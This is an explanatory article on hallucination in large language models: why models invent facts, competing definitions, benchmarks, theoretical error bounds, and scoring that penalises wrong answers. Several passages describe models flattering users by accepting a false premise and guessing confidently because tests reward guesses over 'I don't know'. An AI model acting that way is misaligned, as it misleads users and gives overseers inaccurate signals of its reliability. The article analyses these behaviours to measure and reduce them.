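# Hallucination in large language models: how to define it, measure it, and judge the risk when outputs feed searches and actions

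## How a language model comes to state an invented fact

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, write text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Sometimes they state as fact something plausible that is false or unsupported by their evidence. Researchers call this a hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what counts as one, and it has little in common with human hallucination.

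*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. The prompt asked for an answer in day-month form, and only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Because the dates differ, even a reader who didn't know the true one could tell that at least two were wrong. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong.

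Hallucination has become much rarer since the early models, but it still happens. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, none of them right. In November 2025 the same team asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. Each gave a different and specific expansion, and all were wrong (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

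### Predicting the next word

A model handles text in tokens, chunks that may be a whole word or part of one. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

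P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

When asked for a date in the form DD-MM, a language model assigns nearly all the probability to strings that look like dates, because that is what tends to follow such a request. If the training text repeats one date often enough, that date gets most of the probability. Otherwise, the probability spreads over many dates, and a random pick still produces a well-formed one. This would explain why three attempts gave three answers, although it is inferred from how such models work in general, not measured on DeepSeek-V3.

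Training produces these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it (about 600 billion of them in DeepSeek-V3), to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. False sentences in the training text also cause errors, but the problem with birthdays would remain even if every sentence were true. Kalai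 and colleagues formalize this idea as a lower bound on the errors of pretrained models.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually also aim to get the model to decline when it lacks the answer. This only partly works, and one reason is that most tests score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know".

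Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what such a failure can look like inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads to a "can't answer" reply is on unless something suppresses it. When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people suppress the circuit, and the model answers. When it is about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model stated, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

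The same failure can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The model then suppresses the refusal and generates a plausible answer. This would fit the birthday case fairly well, since Kalai's name appears on many papers and his birthday presumably on few. But Anthropic studied a different model, and its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the fit is only suggestive.

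### Memory, and the text in front of the model

A model can get the answer to a question from its parameters or from its context window. The parameters are a single set of numbers in which training has left traces of a great many documents, so the model can't look up a particular page in them. They stop changing when training stops. If an airline rewrites its refund rules after that, the parameters don't reflect the change. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can process at one time, which holds the question, the earlier conversation and any documents that someone has supplied. If the prompt includes Kalai's CV with the date of birth, the model can read the date instead of having to recall it.

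Reading is usually easier, but it can fail too. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Everything needed for the answer was in the question. (The tokens are partly to blame, since the model does not receive the word letter by letter.)

Neither kind of failure shows in the prose, so an invented reference looks just like a real one. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* that a model produces accurate and fabricated sentences by the same mechanism, predicting plausible text, and with equal fluency.

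In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, an academic, asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) says he caught the error only because the paper was his, and that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel as if it has been checked.

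In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they took from its token probabilities. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

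The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the multiple-choice answers, but so do most people when they ask a model something. When the researchers changed the wording so that hesitant language matched low internal confidence, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had some internal signal of reliability that their ordinary prose did not convey.

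### One refund rule, three set-ups

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website roughly whether a traveller flying to a funeral at short notice could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after the trip. The chatbot invited customers who had already travelled to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fare. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models, but it is a realistic example of a task and a mistake.

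Imagine, then, that the assistant is a language model, and that the true rule allows no claims after travel.

In the simplest case, the model answers from its parameters and the traveller reads the reply. A 90-day window is typical of refund rules, so a model can easily produce one. The traveller can still doubt the answer and open the policy page or ring the airline, but a human reader is a weak check when nothing looks wrong. Moffatt did ring to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the call covered claiming it later. The tribunal thought it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, since a customer has no reason to suppose that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

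In the second version, the model searches before it answers. Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to the question and placing them in the context window; web search is retrieval from the open web. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for "bereavement fare refund after travel". Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The model then continues writing, with the policy page in its context and a link to cite.

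Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. But the search may miss the right page or return an outdated version, and the model may misread the page even when the search finds it. Sharpton and colleagues argue that tools change which failures occur and who has to check for them. The Air Canada reply left the checking to the customer, who could find the contradiction by clicking the link but might not click it if they took it as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer.

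Some systems repeat this loop many times. An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools, without a person approving each step. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses that name for agents that gather and analyse outside information for open-ended research tasks and produce a comprehensive output, typically a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes their working cycle as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Such an agent, asked to compare bereavement fares at thirty airlines, might search for each airline in turn, keep notes and write the comparison from them. If the note on the fourth airline contains an invented 90-day window, the agent may repeat it in the final report without going back to the airline's page.

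In the third version, the model is an agent with a tool that pays refunds. The traveller writes in after the trip. The agent looks up the booking, applies an invented rule, works out the difference in fare and calls the refund tool with a booking number and an amount, which in Moffatt's case would have been $650.88. The invented rule is the reason for the payment, but it may not appear in anything a person reads, and the airline may find the mistake months later in an audit or not at all. If the agent instead invents a rule stricter than the real one, the mistake would be even harder to notice, because a traveller with a good claim would be refused and would probably not pursue it.

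### Declining to answer, and knowing when to

The agent can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. The refund agent could pass the case to a member of staff. Whether abstention helps depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

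Suppose the airline's model receives 100 refund questions and is 90% confident in its answers to 60 of them and 50% confident in its answers to the other 40. If it is well calibrated and answers everything, it gets 74 right (54 in the first group and 20 in the second) and 26 wrong. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, it answers only the first group, with 54 right and 6 wrong, and staff handle the other 40 questions. The airline avoids 20 wrong answers but gives up 20 right ones, which is a good trade if a wrong refund costs it more than a few minutes of staff time.

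An overconfident model might get the same 74 questions right but report 90% confidence on all 100. All 26 errors would then pass the 75% threshold. Although the two models are equally accurate, only the other model's confidence scores help decide which cases a person should see.

A well-calibrated model can still lack the facts. Suppose a model spreads its confidence evenly over all 365 dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The sensible response is to give no date, which the prompt about Kalai's birthday allowed.

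Before giving its model the refund tool, an airline would want figures like these for that model and its own customers' questions. It would want to know how often the model invents a rule, how to tell invented rules from real ones when they read the same, and how much more an invented rule costs when refunds are paid before anyone reads the answer. Anyone who uses a model's output faces the same questions.

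## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

An airline that wants to know how often its assistant invents refund rules must first decide what to count. Suppose the assistant repeats a rule from an outdated help page. The rule is wrong, but the model didn't make it up. Some researchers would call this a hallucination and others would not, so a published hallucination rate means little to a reader who doesn't know which definition it is based on.

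The field has no agreed test for what counts as a hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites two studies of how the term is used. One surveyed definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. The other audited 103 papers and surveyed 171 practitioners, and found much the same.

### The world or the documents

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true. The first researcher is judging faithfulness,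 or whether the documents the model was given or retrieved support a statement. The second is judging factuality, or whether the statement is true of the world.

Evaluators first judged hallucination by faithfulness to a source, because early text generators nearly always worked from one, such as a sentence to translate or an article to summarise, and the output could be compared with it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and this became the standard definition. A chatbot answering from memory has no provided source, so later authors extended "source" to include general knowledge, which blurred the distinction between faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy.

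Faithfulness is easier to judge than factuality because the judge needs only the documents, whereas judging factuality requires someone who can find out the truth. But a faithful answer can be false if the documents are wrong. An airline can use a faithfulness score to learn whether its assistant reads the policy pages properly, but a traveller can't use it to learn what the airline will pay.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that every evaluator state three things: the reference (what counts as true), the view (how much of the reference the model has access to) and the conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). The evaluator then splits the output into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. One false claim makes the output a hallucination. If a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the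 prize record, the model has access to none of it, and the claim is false because Jon Fosse won. In the Holmes case, the verdict depends entirely on the conflict policy. The proposal is more a template for definitions than a definition, but an evaluator who fills it in has to state the standard.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, a split that goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by machines and one by a journalist. Three trained annotators per summary marked any words that the article did not support. They labelled the words intrinsic if the summary had misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it had added something that wasn't there. One system's summary called Sadiq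 Khan a former mayor of London, which was an intrinsic hallucination because the article described him only as a likely candidate. A summary that dated the election to 2016 contained an extrinsic one, because the article never gives the year, even though the date was correct.

Maynez and colleagues called correct additions "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them where they improved a summary. But more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, mostly extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems were primitive by today's standards, and the pretrained ones got more of their additions right, so the 90% figure is probably a poor guide to current models.

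Ji and colleagues defined two kinds of hallucination more precisely. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 but the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Both are failures of faithfulness to the source, but either kind of statement may still be true. Even a statement that contradicts the source may be correct if the source is wrong.

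The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The correct "2016" is therefore an extrinsic hallucination in the 2020 sense, but not a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition. A later taxonomy by Huang and colleagues, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) summarises, uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination", which make it clearer which standard applies. It classes conflicts with the instructions, the context or the answer's own logic as faithfulness hallucinations.

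### What the working definitions take in

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. This definition covers the kind of error that harms readers, and it applies whether or not the model is given source documents, as long as someone knows the right answer. But it groups together errors with different causes, such as an invented birthday, a miscounted letter in DEEPSEEK and a fact that has gone out of date.

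The word "plausible" excludes very little, because current models are fluent enough to make almost anything sound plausible. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with "confident", so that a wrong answer counts as a hallucination only if the model expresses no doubt. The paper audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Annotators can apply this distinction consistently. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a research competition, two annotators labelled a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model stated it as fact, and a wrong answer given with hesitation as an ordinary error. Across 17 models, their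 agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They had verified answers to work from, which made the labelling easier.

Bang and colleagues narrow the term differently. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or prompt. A model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it answers that the latest Summer Olympics were Tokyo 2021. If a supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, though true, and "Mars" is not. Faithfully repeating a false source is therefore a different failure, and so is repeating a popular myth, since the myth is somewhere in the training text.

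The argument for this distinction is that the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer more often will invent less but won't know any more, while search can supply newer facts. The distinction is hard to test because outsiders can't inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models. They also ask about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bookstore in Hong Kong.

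Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, accept the definition but not the workaround, because a model may have learned something from another source that disagrees with Wikipedia. They also spell out what the definition excludes: retrieval errors, stale or skewed training data, and faulty reasoning such as 1+1=3. Their own test makes the model cite a source for each factual claim and then checks the source. In a reference failure, the source doesn't exist or the model has misidentified it. In a content failure, the source is real but does not support the claim. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination, and the rate is

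H = hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims

This doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. If a model has learned a fact but cites the wrong paper for it, the claim counts as a hallucination even though the fact is grounded. That seems an acceptable drawback, since readers can check a citation but not a training set.

The term becomes much broader when applied to agents. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) label a whole run as hallucinated if the agent reaches a coherent, plausible answer that differs from the answer key. They then find the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right, and sort it into one of 14 types. These include invented facts, but also wrong calculations, failures to call a needed tool, and incorrect messages from the user. People can agree on how to apply this definition (annotators initially matched on 98.9%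 of runs), and it covers mistakes in actions as well as in text. But it counts errors that involve no invention, such as forgetting to call a tool, and it misses invented facts in runs that still end with the correct answer.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepHalluBench, a benchmark for agents that write research reports, which covers four kinds of hallucination. Grounding hallucinations are claims that are fabricated or attributed to the wrong document. Intent hallucinations are plans that misread the request or ignore part of it, such as dropping "full-time" from a request for full-time jobs. "Noise-induced" hallucinations occur when the agent finds useful evidence and then neglects it. Propagation occurs when a later step builds on an earlier hallucination.

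Of the four scores, only grounding measures invention directly, and propagation measures how far it spreads. An agent that lists part-time jobs when asked for full-time ones has failed to follow an instruction, but every sentence in its report may still be true. Leaving evidence unused may make invention more likely, but in itself it is incomplete research. Zhan and colleagues warn that the four scores are too different to add up, although they do average them once, to pick hard test questions. Anyone choosing a research agent would want all four, since a list of part-time jobs is useless to someone who needs full-time work, but together they are not a rate of made-up facts.

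### Lies, flattery and the quarrel over the word

On the usual account, lying means saying something you believe is false so that somebody else will believe it. An annotator who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether that belief or aim was present, so they can label the answer false but not a lie.

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even against the evidence, can be just as hard to spot. Liu, Gangal and colleagues imagine a user who writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, but the model answers "Freedstadt" anyway. This is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. It may also be sycophancy, since the model went along with the user's false premise. An evaluator could test this by asking again without the premise and checking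 whether the model still answers "Freedstadt".

The word "hallucination" is itself disputed. In psychiatry it means a vivid perception of something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term because hallucinated text, like a hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater disagree in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They contrast Macbeth, whose usually reliable eyes fail when he sees a dagger that isn't there, with a language model, which has no perception to fail and produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their view, "hallucination" also encourages the wrong fixes and lets developers blame the machine.

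Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that a bullshitter has to be a speaker. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without anyone saying anything, and the same may be true of the output of a model without intentions. Fisher therefore redefines the term so that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but with suitable safeguards they can avoid it. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Two conversations are weak evidence, and Fisher doesn't know what had changed. The default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some support to the idea that models differ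 in whether they assess answers first, although that circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer is true.

Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that Fisher and other critics only partly answered the bullshit argument. The paper adds that the argument has implausible implications and that its rhetoric gets in the way of sensible policy on AI in education.

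"Confabulation" is the other common candidate. Doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without meaning to deceive. It avoids the problem about perception, but Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject it along with the other two because all three describe a program in terms of a human mind. Kim and colleagues report that when one study asked researchers which term they preferred instead, about 40% chose "fabrication".

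The choice of name usually doesn't affect a count, because annotators apply a test rather than a name. Kim and colleagues are an exception, since they give "confabulation" its own test. They reword the question about ten times without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If the model gets every version wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. Trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. The distinction is useful because the correction methods they tried worked far better on illusions. The test does not detect lies, because a right answer on the fourth attempt shows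 that the model could produce the answer, not that it was hiding it.

### One answer, five claims

Imagine an airline with a bereavement discount of 20%, which travellers must claim before they fly. A traveller asks its assistant how much the discount would save on a $1,600 ticket, and whether they can claim it after the trip. The correct answer is $320, and no. The assistant searches and finds two pages on the airline's site: the current fare page, which gives the discount but no deadline, and an old help page that wrongly allows claims up to 90 days after travel. It replies with five claims:

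1. The discount is 20%. (True, and on the fare page.)
2. Grandparents count as close family. (True, but on neither page. The model picked it up in training.)
3. You can claim up to 90 days after travel. (False, but the help page says so.)
4. The Bereavement Travel Code of 2019 guarantees this. (There is no such code.)
5. You would save $360. (Wrong arithmetic.)

| What counts as a hallucination | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rate |
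|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible falsehood | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| Anything the two pages don't support | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 60% |
| Only what the two pages contradict | no | no | no | no | yes | 20% |
| Anything that neither memory nor the pages support, leaving out reasoning errors | no | no | no | yes | no | 20% |
| A run with a wrong final answer | – | – | – | – | – | 100% (1 run of 1) |

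Counting false claims, as Kalai and colleagues do, gives a rate of 60%, and so does counting claims the documents don't support, as Maynez and colleagues do. But the two counts differ in which claims they include: only the first includes claim 3, which is false but supported by the old help page, and only the second includes claim 2, which is true but unsupported. The grounding score in DeepHalluBench would also be 60%, because it too depends on whether the documents support each claim. If the traveller had also asked which papers to send, and the agent had never looked into it, the benchmark would add a separate score for ignoring one request in three.

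With the two pages as the reference, the form that Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose gives a hallucination rate of 20%. The pages don't mention grandparents or the invented code, so claims 2 and 4 are "unknown", and only the arithmetic is false. The definition that Fan and colleagues share with Bang and colleagues also gives 20%, but it counts the invented code instead of the arithmetic. The procedure Fan and colleagues run could give a different rate. Their extractor is meant to keep only claims that come with a citation, so if the assistant had cited sources only for claims 1, 3 and 4, the rate would be one in three.

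Under the rule in *AgentHallu*, the whole run fails because the amount and the deadline are both wrong. If both were correct, the rate would fall to zero, even though the reply would still contain the imaginary Code of 2019.

Whether a false claim counts as a hallucination also depends on its wording. If the assistant had written "I'm not sure, but I think you have 90 days", the annotators of *Halluscoring 2026* would have marked claim 3 as an ordinary error, and the 60% figure for plausible falsehoods would have fallen to 40%.

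The airline needs more than any one of these percentages, because each error needs a different fix. Deleting the old help page will fix claim 3, and having the assistant use a calculator will fix claim 5. The model made up claim 4, so fixing it requires a check on citations or a model that invents less. It is therefore most useful to label each claim with whether it is true, which source supports it if any, whether the model hedged, and where any error came from. With those labels and a record of whether the final answer was right, the airline can calculate every rate in the table and compare its assistant with published figures, whichever definition they use.

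## Why training and test scores reward guessing

The airline's assistant cited a Bereavement Travel Code that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues try to explain such errors statistically, without looking inside a model. They argue that pretraining leads to falsehoods even when the training text is error-free, and that later training does not remove them because tests reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically. Their argument about tests combines a very simple proof with a claim about how developers behave.

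### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from an error-free training set. But neither kind of model matches the distribution of human text, which is the aim of pretraining. A proof that pretrained models make errors must therefore use the fact that they match that distribution fairly well.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, a yes/no quiz they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the quiz items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The paper then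 proves that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model, when it writes, produces an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items it gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, add up the probability the model gives them, and compare the total with the probability they have in the training distribution. The gap is δ.

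The proof handles the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, the threshold for acceptance. A calibrated model still gives statements at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to true statements, so the rest goes to errors.

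For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, one date is valid and 364 are errors, ignoring leap years. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It therefore gets only the false half of the quiz right, and err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, rounds to the same percentage.

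Now suppose that "I don't know" also counts as valid and the model always says it. Its error rate is then zero. The bound allows this because δ rises to 1 when the model puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never appears in the training text.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that correction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

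### Facts that appear once

The bound gives a usable number only if we can work out how hard the quiz is, which is possible for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) showed that a calibrated model invents such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. The 2025 paper applies this to questions and answers, and allows for "I don't know" in the training data. Its singleton rate is

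sr = |S| / N

where S is the set of questions that the training data answers exactly once, and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The first correction is about half a percentage point and the second about one and a half, so the model errs at least 18% of the time, minus δ. With only a million mentions, the second correction would be about 12 points and the bound would be much weaker.

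The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions are about one million celebrities, then 95% of the people in the data are singletons, but the singleton rate is still 20%. A model could in theory remember every singleton perfectly and still make these errors, because they concern people the training data never mentions. The singleton rate estimates how often a question will be about one of those people. This estimate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often, the error rate should be higher.

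The bound is almost exact for facts of this kind. The paper describes a simple calibrated algorithm that memorizes every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly. The algorithm's error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it and are simple enough to control completely. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The researchers varied the singleton rate, the share of records that appeared only once, and counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not in the set of true records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem because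 miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

They then deliberately added miscalibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tested. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, so the result is useful if it holds at scale. But they tested it on bigram models and by fine-tuning existing language models, not by pretraining a large one.

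The singleton rate does not explain every invention. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretrained models to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once. Their examples include references to books and articles, which are among the best-known things that models make up. The 2025 paper attributes other errors to poor models, meaning models that can't represent a pattern or haven't learned it well. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the "she" or "he" is further back. If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK seems to be similar, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Falsehoods in the training text,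 unusual questions and problems that no computer can solve efficiently also cause errors.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

None of this forces the finished assistant to hallucinate. Post-training no longer has to match the distribution of text, so a developer can reward the model for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why this could not eliminate hallucinations, and they blame those that remain on tests that reward guessing.

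Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so guessing scores higher than saying "I don't know" whenever c is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where c is 1/365, and for a model with web search when the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, eight of them from two well-known leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use right/wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to mark replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user much gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets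 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for influence. One of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes some tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer, but the leaderboard leaves those out.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

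Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that gives many more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini would rank above its gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it answered 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%.

The same figures also weaken the argument a little. OpenAI released a model that was two points less accurate but made about a third as many errors, so developers can resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but say that the tests motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, since developers advertise their scores on these benchmarks. But the paper is theoretical and includes no experiment that changes the grading, trains a model on it,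 and measures whether the model hallucinates less.

### Charging for errors

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs k points. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c)·k

points for answering. The test designer wants answering to pay only if c is above some threshold t, so the expected score should be exactly zero when c = t. Solving t − (1 − t)·k = 0 gives

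k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 therefore means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. (The September 2025 PDF misprints the second penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.) A threshold of 0 is ordinary right/wrong grading.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions | o4-mini, per 100 questions |
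|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −212 | −651 |

The last two columns apply the penalties to the SimpleQA results. Even the smallest penalty reverses the ranking, but both models then score below 0, which is what a program would get by always answering "I don't know". Only 46% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were right, which is below all three thresholds. The comparison is rather unfair to both models, which might have abstained more if their prompts had mentioned a penalty.

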